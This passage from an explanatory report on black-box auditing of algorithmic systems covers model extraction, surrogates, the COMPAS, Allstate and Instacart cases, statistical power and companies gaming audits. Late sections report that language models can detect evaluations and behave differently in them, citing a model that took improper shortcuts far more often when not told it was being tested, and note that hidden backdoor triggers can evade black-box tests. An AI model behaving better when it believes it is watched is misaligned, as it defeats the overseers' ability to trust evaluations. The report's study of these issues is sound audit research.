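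ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*<sub>d</sub>*x*<sub>d</sub>

Each query therefore gives the attacker one linear equation. A model with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknown numbers, so *d* + 1 queries will normally recover it, just as four queries recovered the ranking rule. Recovering one of the Amazon models took 1,485 queries and about two and a half minutes. A BigML decision tree trained on German credit data took 1,150 queries. Using only the predicted category, without the confidence value, the researchers still matched several kinds of model on more than 99% of possible inputs, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

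Those models were tiny by today's standards. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI language models for less than $20, using details of word probabilities that the company's interface returned. The other layers stayed hidden, and OpenAI and Google later changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. A more common way to copy a large model is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers. The copy can behave much like the original, but it has its own parameters, so inspecting them doesn't reveal how the original works.

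An auditor of a large system will therefore usually have to settle for finding out which inputs matter or fitting a surrogate.

### Finding out which inputs matter

Feature attribution methods divide responsibility for an output among the inputs. In one simple version, the auditor takes 1,000 CVs, shuffles the career breaks among them at random, submits them again and counts how many decisions change. If shuffling the breaks changes 120 decisions and shuffling the hobbies changes two, breaks affect the decisions much more. However, shuffling can produce impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with a fifteen-year break, and decisions about them are poor evidence of how the software treats real people.

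Changing one input at a time can also mislead an auditor when inputs interact. Suppose the software gives ten extra points to applicants who have both a degree and a professional licence, but none to applicants who have only one. If the auditor starts with an applicant who has both, removing either one lowers the score by ten points, so the two appear to be worth twenty points together. If the auditor starts with an applicant who has neither, adding either one leaves the score unchanged, so both appear to be worth nothing.

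A popular solution is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members. It averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. The licence contributes nothing if it is added before the degree and ten points if it is added after, so its Shapley value is five. The degree also gets five, which brings the total to the correct ten. But getting a licence never raises an applicant's score by five points. The Shapley value divides the credit sensibly, but it doesn't predict how a change to someone's CV would affect their score, which is often what a rejected applicant wants to know.

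### Surrogate models and fidelity

Surrogates are often decision trees, which people can read because they sort cases with a short series of yes-or-no questions. A surrogate's fidelity is the share of cases in the audit set on which it gives the same output as the system.

Fidelity depends on which cases are in the audit set. Tramèr and colleagues measured it both on data that resembled the training data and on inputs drawn at random from all possible values. An auditor interested in the effects on people should give more weight to the realistic data, because many random inputs describe applicants unlike any real person. But random inputs can reveal a part of the rule that doesn't apply to any of the available records.

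A high fidelity score can also be nearly meaningless. If an employer's software shortlists 200 of 4,000 applicants, a surrogate that rejects everyone matches the software's decision for 3,800 of them, which gives it a fidelity of 95%.

Even a surrogate that has learned most of the rule can be badly wrong about a small group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants have foreign degrees and the software rejects them all, but the auditor's surrogate doesn't use the country a degree comes from.

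| Applicants | Number | Shortlisted by the software | Shortlisted by the surrogate | Same decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic degree | 900 | 270 | 270 | 880 |
| Foreign degree | 100 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| All | 1,000 | 270 | 300 | 950 |

The fidelity is again 95%. The surrogate gives both groups a selection rate of 30%, and so an impact ratio of 1, but the software's real impact ratio is zero. Reporting fidelity separately for each group would help here, since it is 98% for domestic degrees and 70% for foreign ones. A better precaution is to calculate selection rates from the system's own decisions and use the surrogate only to look for possible explanations.

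### How COMPAS uses age

Reconstructions of real systems often start from old records, because outsiders can't query the systems themselves. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to reconstruct part of COMPAS, the program behind the fairness dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe. They used the scores and criminal records from Broward County that ProPublica had published, and added probation data from the county clerk. But they still lacked important inputs. COMPAS relies partly on a questionnaire, and they had none of the 12 answers about work and education or the 10 about substance abuse.

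These gaps make an ordinary surrogate unreliable. If young defendants tend to give worse answers about work, a surrogate that lacks those answers will attribute their effect to age.

The researchers got around this by using Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which gives the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum. A higher age and a higher age at first arrest lower the score, while everything else can only raise it. The lowest possible score at any age therefore belongs to someone with no earlier arrests and no other risk factors. If the data contains such people at most ages, a plot of scores against age will have a clear lower edge. That edge shows the effect of age, regardless of the missing answers of people above it. If the guide's formula were literally true, the edge would be a straight line.

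The edge was a curve. For the violence score, the researchers estimated how much each additional year lowers it:

| Age | Reduction in the score per year |
|---|---|
| Up to about 22 | 0.205 |
| About 22 to 35 | 0.070 |
| About 35 to 48 | 0.040 |
| Over about 48 | 0.025 |

A year of age makes about eight times as much difference to the violence score at 20 as at 50. The general reoffending score also flattened with age, from 0.056 per year for the youngest defendants to 0.021 for those over 50. The researchers fitted the violence curve to 92 people and the general curve to 100, and removed fewer than ten people per score because their recorded ages seemed wrong.

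The method assumes that people with the lowest-risk answers to every question appear in the data at most ages, which Rudin and colleagues could only partly check. These people's current age also equals their age at first arrest, so the edge can't separate the effects of the two.

Northpointe disputed the paper, replying that its guide contained a "clearly informal description" and that transformations of variables were beyond its scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote this reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. They point out that the informal description is an equation and that the reply is consistent with a curved age effect. Northpointe did correct them by noting that COMPAS counts arrests, not charges. When the researchers switched to arrests, the pattern for criminal history became somewhat clearer, but they still couldn't recover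 the rule.

Readers of the guide could reasonably have taken the equation literally. A company's explanations can mislead an auditor even if nobody intends them to.

Rudin and colleagues describe Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole after someone entered wrong information on his COMPAS form. He found the mistake, but without the scoring formula he couldn't show that it had changed his score.

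### Different rules can fit the same outputs

The COMPAS study also illustrates the main objection to reverse engineering, which is that models with different inputs can fit the same outputs almost equally well. ProPublica had fitted a model to the scores and found that Black defendants got higher ones even after allowing for age, sex and criminal history. But its model assumed that age had a straight-line effect. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from the general score and used four kinds of model to predict what remained, with and without race as an input. Each kind was almost as accurate without race as with it. For the most accurate kind, the typical error was 0.506 points with race and 0.520 without it.

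"The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction" hypothesizes that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. The paper's models couldn't predict the remaining part of the score very well, so much of the formula is still unknown. ProPublica calculated the unequal error rates it reported by comparing scores with new charges, so those rates would be the same whatever formula produced the scores.

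A surrogate can imitate a system faithfully without using the same rules. Suppose every applicant in an employer's files who took a career break later worked part-time, and nobody else did. A surrogate that deducts points for part-time work will then match software that deducts points for career breaks in every case, so the files cannot show which rule the software uses.

If an auditor with black-box access suspects that part-time work is the real reason, they can find out by submitting a CV with a break and no part-time work. The objection is therefore much stronger against reconstructions from old records than against those based on new queries.

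If the auditor has only old records, it is more honest to report a range for how much the system might depend on a factor such as race. Rudin and colleagues mention a separate analysis by Aaron Fisher and others, who looked among all the models of a given type that imitate COMPAS well for the ones that depend most and least on race. If even the model that depends least on race uses it heavily, the auditor has strong evidence that COMPAS does too. If the range includes zero, the auditor can't tell from the records whether COMPAS depends on race.

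Even a reconstruction that matched the system on every possible input would leave some questions open. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that black-box tests can't reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. An auditor could prove that the ranking software deducts four points for each year of a career break without learning whether the developers chose that deduction or the software learned it from past hiring decisions. The difference could decide a claim of intentional discrimination, but matters less in a disparate-impact case.

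### An insurer's price rises and a welfare score

In 2013 the insurer Allstate asked regulators in Maryland to approve new car insurance prices. It had a new model of its customers' risk but wanted to move them gradually from their old prices to those based on the new model. The Markup (2020) found the filing in a public database. For each of 92,792 policies, the filing listed the current price, the price under the new risk model and the price Allstate proposed to charge during the transition.

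The reporters first fitted a linear formula that predicted the proposed price from the other two. It explained more than 99% of the variation, but when they plotted its errors, they found a distinct group of 1,831 customers, about 2% of the total. These customers faced increases of 9.5% to 20%, while nobody else faced an increase of much more than 5%.

The reporters then fitted a decision tree with three levels of questions to 80% of the policies and tested it on the rest. It correctly sorted 99.69% of the test cases into three categories: a large increase, a small increase, and a decrease or no change. The large increases went to customers who already paid more than $1,883.97 for six months and whose price under the new model was at least $381 higher. For example, the new model's price was about 22% higher than the current price for each of two 32-year-old men in the same county. The one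 who paid $814 would have been charged 4.8% more, and the one who paid $2,617 would have been charged 20% more.

A tree that put every customer facing a large increase in the small-increase category would still have been right in about 98% of the test cases, so the 99.69% is less impressive than it sounds. The better evidence is that the tree correctly identified 356 of the 366 customers in the test data who faced a large increase. However, in the full data, 200 customers met both conditions for a large increase but were due to get only about 5%.

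The Markup called the result a "suckers list" of big spenders whom Allstate planned to charge even more. The decision tree shows who would have paid more but not why. The reporters relied on Allstate's filings for the reason. According to the filings, the adjustments depended partly on "retention models" that estimated how customers would react to a price change. Those models used dozens of characteristics, including the age of the youngest driver and the number of vehicles. The tree's cut-off at $1,883.97 may approximate a more complicated calculation.

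Maryland rejected the plan as unfairly discriminatory. According to The Markup's *Investigations and Tools*, Allstate called the analysis "inaccurate and misleading" because the plan never took effect. That is a good reason not to assume that any customer paid these prices, but it doesn't contradict the finding about what Allstate proposed to charge.

Sometimes journalists can get the rule itself. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* describes how *Le Monde* used freedom-of-information law to obtain the source code that France's family benefits agency had used to score households for the risk of improper payments. The version used from 2014 to 2020 had 33 variables, and the code gave the exact weight of every value they could take, so the reporters could calculate scores directly. A person who worked and received disability benefits scored 0.66 on average,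 above the level of about 0.6 at which investigations usually began. A family with a stable income averaged 0.33.

The code also contained a rule that an outsider querying the system could easily have missed. A household's score rose if its last email to the agency was three or four months old, but fell if the email was more recent or a month older. Someone who tested one month and six months would have seen the score fall both times and had no reason to try the months in between.

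Even with the code, the reporters lacked data on how the 33 variables occur together in real households, so some of their invented profiles may be rare. They also couldn't compare error rates between groups, because the agency didn't release results for individual investigations.

### What shoppers' screens revealed about Instacart

In 2025 three American organisations investigated prices on Instacart, a grocery delivery platform. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes how 437 volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop into their baskets at the same time and sent in screenshots. The researchers ran five such tests, each at a different Target or Safeway store, and could use the results from 193 people.

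Different shoppers saw different prices for 74% of the items. On those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. The shoppers also fell into groups whose members saw identical prices for the whole basket. At a Target in Saint Paul, nearly every shopper belonged to one of seven such groups.

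The researchers found it harder to establish why a shopper was in one group rather than another. They tested whether age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart predicted the prices, and found only small differences that were not statistically significant. Instacart told them that it assigned customers to price tests at random and used no personal or demographic data in the tests. It also said that brands advertising on the platform might use data on shoppers' behaviour to set discounts.

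The screenshots are strong evidence that prices differed, but weak evidence of the reason. The results fit Instacart's explanation, but they would also fit a system that sorted people by something the researchers didn't measure. The tests averaged fewer than 40 usable participants each, so they could have missed a modest effect of income or race. The researchers also hadn't asked about shopping history in the Safeway tests, which covered three of the five stores.

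Instacart announced on 22 December 2025 that it was ending the price tests (Fortune, 2025), so outsiders can no longer repeat the experiment with more shoppers.

On 28 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) opened an inquiry into personalised pricing and pay, seeking the information that the screenshots couldn't provide. The agency ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Uber and Walmart, to document the inputs, tools and procedures they use to set prices, according to James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*. The orders are part of a market study and don't accuse any company of breaking the law. But if a company doesn't answer within 45 days of receiving its order, the agency can ask a federal court to compel it.

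## What does a black-box test miss when the company is honest?

A company can answer every query truthfully, hand over accurate records and still end up with a misleading audit. The auditor may have data on too few people to detect a gap, or may test the software on CVs unlike those real applicants send.

### Too few people to detect a gap

Before running a significance test, the auditor should work out its power, which is the probability that the test will detect a gap of a given size if the gap is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two groups of equal size, *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes for medical researchers, gives the number of people needed in each group:

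n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true selection rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| True selection rates | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | About 290 |
| 30% and 25% | About 1,250 |
| 30% and 29% | About 32,600 |

Detecting a gap one-fifth as large takes about 26 times as many people. The employer with 1,000 male and 800 female applicants has too few to detect even the five-point gap reliably. If the true rates are 30% and 25%, an audit of that size will find a significant difference only about 65% of the time. An auditor who reports "no significant difference" should therefore also report the smallest gap the audit could reliably have detected, here about six percentage points.

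In a probe, the auditor can send more CVs, and paired tests need fewer of them. In a test on past decisions, the auditor has to wait for more applicants or pool records from several years or employers. If, while waiting, the auditor repeats an ordinary significance test after each of ten equal batches of applicants and stops at the first significant result, the risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%.

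Sequential tests avoid this. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which the auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets, as decisions arrive, that the software favours one group. The auditor can check the balance after every decision and report a gap as soon as it reaches $20. If the software selects both groups at the same rate, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 and raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The method also allows for changes in the software or the applicants during the audit. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) uses sequential testing in audits by query, to reach a reliable decision with as few queries as possible.

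### Groups within groups

Software can treat men and women alike, and Black and white applicants alike, while rejecting every Black woman. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, illustrate this with a system that selects only Black men and white women. If all four groups are the same size, the selection rates are:

| | Black | White | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
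| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

New York's auditors would notice, because the city's rules require impact ratios for combinations of sex and race. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Two sexes and seven categories of race and ethnicity make 14 groups. Adding four age bands and disability status makes 112, so the 1,800 applicants in the running example would average 16 per group.

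A bias test can miss even severe discrimination against groups that small. The software shortlisted 27.8% of all applicants, so the rate for a group of 16 would be significantly lower only if the software rejected all 16. Even that result would not be significant after the usual correction for testing 112 groups at once. The problem gets worse as the overall rejection rate rises. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates that if the software rejects 90% of applicants overall, a group of fewer than 35 can never show a significant disadvantage.

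Ferrara and colleagues recommend replacing fixed thresholds with tests that adapt to the size of the group, including a Bayesian estimate for the smallest groups. This prevents an auditor from mistaking noise for bias, or wide uncertainty for evidence that there is no bias. The tests can't add applicants to the sample, though, so an auditor studying a small group may have to rely on paired tests instead.

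With many traits, even searching through the groups becomes difficult. Twenty yes-or-no traits produce more than a million complete combinations, and about 3.5 billion groups if a group may leave some traits unspecified. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a disadvantaged group is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning, in which a program has to find a simple rule that predicts the decisions slightly better than a coin toss, if such a rule exists. In an audit, the rule may use only protected traits.

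An example shows why the two problems are equivalent. Suppose software selects half of all applicants but only 30% of women over 50, who make up a tenth of applicants. A rule that predicts rejection for women over 50 and selection for everyone else will be right 54% of the time. Finding the disadvantaged group therefore gives a rule that beats a coin toss, and any rule that beats a coin toss identifies a group that the software treats differently.

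Under standard assumptions in computer science, no algorithm can quickly solve the learning problem, and therefore the audit, on every dataset, even when the rules are simple combinations of traits. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) adds that establishing whether a disadvantaged group exists, without identifying it, is also hard.

These results concern the worst case, and ordinary machine-learning methods often do well on real data. Kearns and colleagues used fast regression methods to search for disadvantaged groups defined by 18 protected attributes in a dataset on communities and crime. An auditor can directly check the gap for any group such a search finds. A disadvantaged group may still exist if the search finds nothing, unless the data is regular enough for the guarantees in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* to apply.

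Kearns and colleagues also multiply each group's gap by its share of the population, which keeps the data requirement manageable. But Ferrara and colleagues object that this gives little weight to severe discrimination against a small group. By this measure, a 50-point gap for 1% of applicants counts for less than a 10-point gap for 10% of applicants.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Some failures affect very few people in any group. For example, the ranking software might give a score of zero to any CV with an unusual character in the surname. If a proportion *p* of CVs trigger the failure, the chance that *n* random test CVs all miss it is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/*n*. An auditor who sees no failures in 1,000 tests can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 0.3%. A vendor that processes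 a million CVs a year could still have up to 3,000 failures. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups. If only 300 of the 30,000 test CVs came from people over 60, the upper bound for that group would be 1%.

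*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to tests that try to make language models produce harmful output. AdvBench, a public test set, has 520 prompts. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance of passing all 520, and a model that fails half as often would have a 77% chance. A perfect result is therefore almost no evidence that a developer has halved the failure rate. A test of this size is useful for more common failures, because a model that fails once in 100 prompts would have less than a 1% chance of passing all 520.

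Auditors can run fewer tests by concentrating on inputs that are likely to cause failures. For *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three language models school maths problems with varied names and numbers. Failures clustered heavily in certain versions of a problem. On one problem about coloured balls, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

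The researchers' method learns which input values cause failures and tests them more often. It then corrects for the oversampling. If an input is tested 100 times as often as it would be under random sampling, each failure on it counts as one-hundredth of a failure. Random sampling would need about 10 million runs to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10%. In the best case, targeted sampling reached the same precision as random sampling with 156 times fewer runs, but the savings in other cases were often much smaller.

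This works only if the auditor finds some failures to learn from, and Kim and colleagues left out the combinations of model and problem where they saw too few. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead uses a small test to forecast how risk grows with the much larger number of queries in real use.

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant behaviour with a hidden trigger that no efficient black-box test will detect. An honest company that outsources training could fall victim to this, so it needs to control who trains its models.

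### Precise answers about the wrong applicants

A larger audit sample doesn't help if it differs from the applicants the software actually handles. For example, ranking software might shortlist 32% of applicants without a career break and 12% of those with one, regardless of sex. If 35% of the women and 10% of the men who apply to the employer have had a break, the software shortlists 25% of the women and 30% of the men. If the auditor tests it on recent graduates, of whom 5% in each group have had a break, it shortlists 31% of both. Testing 100,000 graduates would give the auditor a very precise estimate of no gap, even though the gap among the employer's applicants is five points.

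*P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of error on census data. The researchers trained a model to predict which Californians earned more than $50,000 a year. On Californian data, the demographic parity gap between men and women was one percentage point. When the researchers audited the same model with data from other states, their estimate of the gap was off by about 13 points on average. An auditor who tolerated gaps of up to 20 points would have wrongly failed the model with data from any of six states, including Utah and Wyoming.

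The simplest remedy is to test the software on logs of real use, such as the employer's own application files. If the logs are too private to share, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the company run the model on its own data and release a protected copy of the inputs and results. In one version, the company randomly replaces some entries with other values. The auditor knows how often this happens, and so can correct the group totals without learning whether any particular entry is genuine. In another, the company generates artificial records that preserve the relationships between group, outcome and decision. Both versions add noise, and both depend on the company's honesty because the auditor no longer queries the model directly.

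An auditor can also take a benchmark from the wrong population. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, simulated audits of decisions about people in different neighbourhoods. Even a fair system produces some gaps by chance, and their usual size depends on where people live. A threshold meant to flag 5% of fair systems flagged up to 21% of them when the auditor had set it on a different population.

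Jafta and colleagues reduced the false-alarm rate to between 3.4% and 6.2% by simulating fair decisions for the population under audit and setting the threshold from the results. But the audit then caught only 22.4% of the unfair systems, down from 27.4%. Someone also has to decide in advance which regional differences are legitimate. Flood insurance should presumably cost more on a flood plain, but lowering a person's credit score because they live in a poor neighbourhood is much harder to defend.

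### The model is only one step in the decision

New York's test at the median can understate a gap among the highest scorers even if men's and women's scores are equally spread out. This can happen, for example, if both sets of scores follow bell curves and the women's average is 0.15 standard deviations lower.

| Men above the cut-off | Women above the cut-off | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 0.88 |
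| 30% | 25% | 0.83 |
| 10% | 7.6% | 0.76 |
| 2% | 1.4% | 0.69 |

The auditor should therefore use the employer's actual cut-off, or report results for several if the employer changes it from job to job.

Recruiters can narrow the gap or widen it further. If the software shortlists 300 of 1,000 men and 250 of 1,000 women, its impact ratio is 0.83. If recruiters then interview 150 of those men and 105 of those women, the ratio for their step is 0.84. Both steps pass the four-fifths rule, but overall, 15% of the men and 10.5% of the women get interviews, a ratio of 0.70.

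*Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) warns that a system can appear fair in a laboratory and still lead to discrimination in use. It recommends that audits also examine the organisation's procedures and how the system changes its operators' behaviour. For hiring, the auditor could start by comparing selection rates at every stage from application to job offer. This requires the employer's records, because the vendor normally knows only what its software recommended.

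### Updates after the audit

An audit describes the version the auditor tested. A vendor that updates its software monthly could release eleven new versions between two of New York's yearly audits. The EU AI Act, as Cen and Alur summarise it, requires continuing monitoring, as well as a new assessment whenever a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. Smaller updates may still change a group's results. An auditor with black-box access can reduce this risk by running the same audit set on every new version, as long as the applicant pool hasn't changed much.

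*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies whether an auditor could approve updates in advance. Earlier theory required an updated model to give the same answers on chosen test inputs, which left almost no room for meaningful changes. In Ajarra and Basu's approach, the company tells the auditor which family of models it may switch to, and the auditor identifies which models in that family would keep the demographic parity gap the same. This is always possible in theory for a finite family, but not for every infinite one. The company must also know in advance which models it might use, and a model with the same gap may still reject different people.

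Measuring the effect of updates afterwards takes a lot of data. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, simulated 2,000 audits that compared updated models with the original ones on the same people. The audits measured whether updating had changed the gap between two groups in how often the models recognised qualified people. Each audit covered 1,250 people in each of ten periods. With a standard method of calculating uncertainty, 1,919 of the audits couldn't determine whether the gap had narrowed, widened or stayed within half a percentage point. Of the rest, 78 were right and three were wrong. Another common method, applied to the same data, produced 376 right conclusions but 43 wrong ones, including 13 that wrongly found that the gap had narrowed.

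Averaging over more periods doesn't necessarily help. If two groups have identical rates, chance differences in either direction look like a gap, so the original model can seem less fair than it was. In one example by Ceross and Zhu, an update widened the true gap from zero to five points, but the average estimate of the increase was only three points, however many periods the auditor included. They advise auditors to decide beforehand how large a change matters and to report each group's results separately. Separate results would show whether a gap narrowed because the group that was doing better now does worse.

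### A gap without a known cause

In the example with career breaks, the auditor can establish from the outputs that breaks account for the whole difference. If women had taken breaks as rarely as men, the software would have shortlisted 30% of both. But the outputs don't show where the penalty came from. A developer may have chosen it, the software may have learned it from past hiring decisions, or the employer may have switched on an optional filter.

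The remedy depends on the cause. Changing the training data won't help if the employer's filter is responsible, and switching off the filter won't help if the model learned the pattern from old decisions. An auditor can test for the filter by rerunning the CVs with the vendor's default settings, or by comparing several employers that use the same software. The auditor will usually need the training records, the code or the developers' account to tell a learned pattern from a deliberate rule.

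## Can a company pass a black-box audit without being fair?

In a black-box audit, a company that knows which queries come from the auditor can answer them differently from everyone else's. Companies get plenty of warning of compulsory audits. In New York the employer hires the auditor, and regulators generally have to notify a platform before auditing it, according to Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. An auditor could therefore find equal selection rates for men and women in the ranking software while real applicants get quite different results.

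### Two tests that companies saw coming

In the best-known case of this kind, Volkswagen and its Audi and Porsche brands sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected an official emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the US Environmental Protection Agency's account of the case. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

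The official tests had missed the software for years. Researchers at West Virginia University raised the first doubts after measuring emissions on the road instead of in a laboratory. Regulators then investigated and demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted installing the software, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

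A less clear-cut case comes from Japan, where regulators in 2024 were looking for scams in Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers*, published on 31 December 2025, reports from internal Meta documents that staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find fraudulent advertisements, repeated those searches and deleted whatever looked fraudulent. They wanted to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such advertisements a week, and none in the last four days of the campaign. Japan did not impose the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared, and Meta went on to use the tactic in other countries.

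Meta replied that this was not misleading, because it had removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair point, and it distinguishes Meta from Volkswagen, whose cars kept polluting on the road. But the regulators' searches no longer gave them a representative sample of what users saw. If their search terms turned up 5% of all scam advertisements, deleting that 5% would mean the searches found none, while the other 95% stayed online.

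Language models can often recognise a test and may behave differently in one, even if nobody at the company planned it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use well above chance. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a small experiment that its author calls tentative, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took improper shortcuts in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned a test of its behaviour. The difference can also go the other way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use.

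### How few answers would have to change

Suppose an auditor sends the ranking software 200 men's CVs and 200 women's CVs, and accepts a demographic parity gap of up to five percentage points. The software would shortlist 60 men (30%) and 48 women (24%), so it should fail. If the company changes the software's answers for two of the rejected women, the women's rate rises to 25% and the software passes.

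Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the general rule. One changed answer moves one group's selection rate by 1 divided by the size of that group, so it has the most effect in the smaller group. To pass, the company must change at least this many answers, rounded up:

*m* = (*d* − *ε*) × *n*<sub>min</sub>

Here *d* is the true gap in the audit set, *ε* is the gap the auditor tolerates, and *n*<sub>min</sub> is the size of the smaller group. In the example, *m* is (0.06 − 0.05) × 200, or 2.

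An unbalanced audit set makes this easier. With 360 men and 40 women, changing one woman's answer moves the women's rate by 2.5 points, enough to hide an excess of one point. One changed answer can also decide the result under the four-fifths rule when the impact ratio is close to the threshold. If the software shortlists 60 of 200 men and 47 of 200 women, the ratio is 0.78, and shortlisting one more woman raises it to the required 0.80.

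The auditor can try to catch such changes with check queries, for which it already knows how the system answers ordinary users. Suppose the audit set contains *n* queries, of which *k* are check queries that the company can't distinguish from the rest. If the company changes *m* answers, the chance that at least one of them belongs to a check query is about:

1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With 40 check queries among 400 and two changed answers, the auditor's chance of catching at least one change is 1 − (1 − 2/400)<sup>40</sup>, or about 18%. If the company could recognise a fifth of the check queries and leave their answers unchanged, the chance would drop to about 15%. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the two changes, the auditor would need to know more than 300 of the 400 answers in advance.

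Larger deceptions are much easier to catch:

| Part of the gap hidden | Answers changed out of 400 | Chance that 40 check queries catch it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 2 | 18% |
| 5 percentage points | 10 | 64% |
| 10 percentage points | 20 | 87% |

Check queries therefore work well against a company with a large gap to hide and badly against one that is just over the limit. Even an 18% chance of being caught might deter a company if the penalty resembled Volkswagen's, but it is unlikely to do so if the penalty is small or the company can blame a technical fault.

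### What can change after the audit

A company can also answer every query honestly and then change its decisions about people the auditor didn't check. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, ask how far a company could widen the gap after certification while still giving the same answer in every case that the auditor had checked. They prove that a sufficiently flexible company can always widen it by at least:

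(*N* − *B*)/*s*<sub>max</sub>

- *N* is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap: rejected members of the favoured group and selected members of the other group.
- *B* is the number of decisions the auditor can check.
- *s*<sub>max</sub> is the size of the larger group.

Each reversal widens the gap by 1 divided by the size of that person's group, so by at least 1/*s*<sub>max</sub>. The auditor can block at most *B* reversals, so at least *N* − *B* remain possible.

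Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply, and the software selects 2,750 of the men and 2,250 of the women. The company could widen the gap by selecting the 2,250 rejected men and rejecting the 2,250 selected women, so *N* is 4,500. If the auditor checks 1,000 of these decisions, the bound is (4,500 − 1,000)/5,000, or 0.70. The gap could grow by 70 percentage points. If the auditor has divided the checks equally between the two groups, the result is:

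| | Men selected | Women selected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the audit | 2,750 (55%) | 2,250 (45%) | 10 points |
| Afterwards, in the worst case | 4,500 (90%) | 500 (10%) | 80 points |

This calculation is a best case for the auditor because it assumes that all 1,000 checks fall on the 4,500 decisions that matter. A random sample of 1,000 applicants would include only about 450 of them, so the gap could still increase by 81 points. But an auditor who checked only rejected men and selected women couldn't use those answers to estimate the gap. Verma and colleagues show that the bound generally rises if the same audit set must also give an accurate estimate.

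Augustin Godinot and others proved in 2024 that, for very flexible models, no strategy for choosing black-box queries can do better than random sampling. This is because an auditor who has seen such a model's answers to 1,000 CVs still can't be certain of its answer to the next one, since it can give any answer to any CV. If the ranking software had to be a simple sum of points, a few audited scores would determine all the others.

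The assumption of unlimited flexibility is more realistic than it sounds. Godinot and colleagues point out that a company can override selected answers without retraining its model, so the system as a whole can be flexible even if the model is simple.

The assumption about motive is much harder to accept, because Verma and colleagues model a company that wants the widest gap it can get. To reach the second row of the table, the employer would have to reject 1,750 women it had judged good enough and select 1,750 men it had turned down, which few employers would want. Discrimination by software is more often a by-product of saving money or imitating past decisions, and the bound doesn't predict how far the gap would grow then. When Verma and colleagues restricted the company to ordinary types of model, such as logistic regression and neural networks, the gap grew by less than the bound, even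 though they still chose the most biased model they could find that matched the audited answers.

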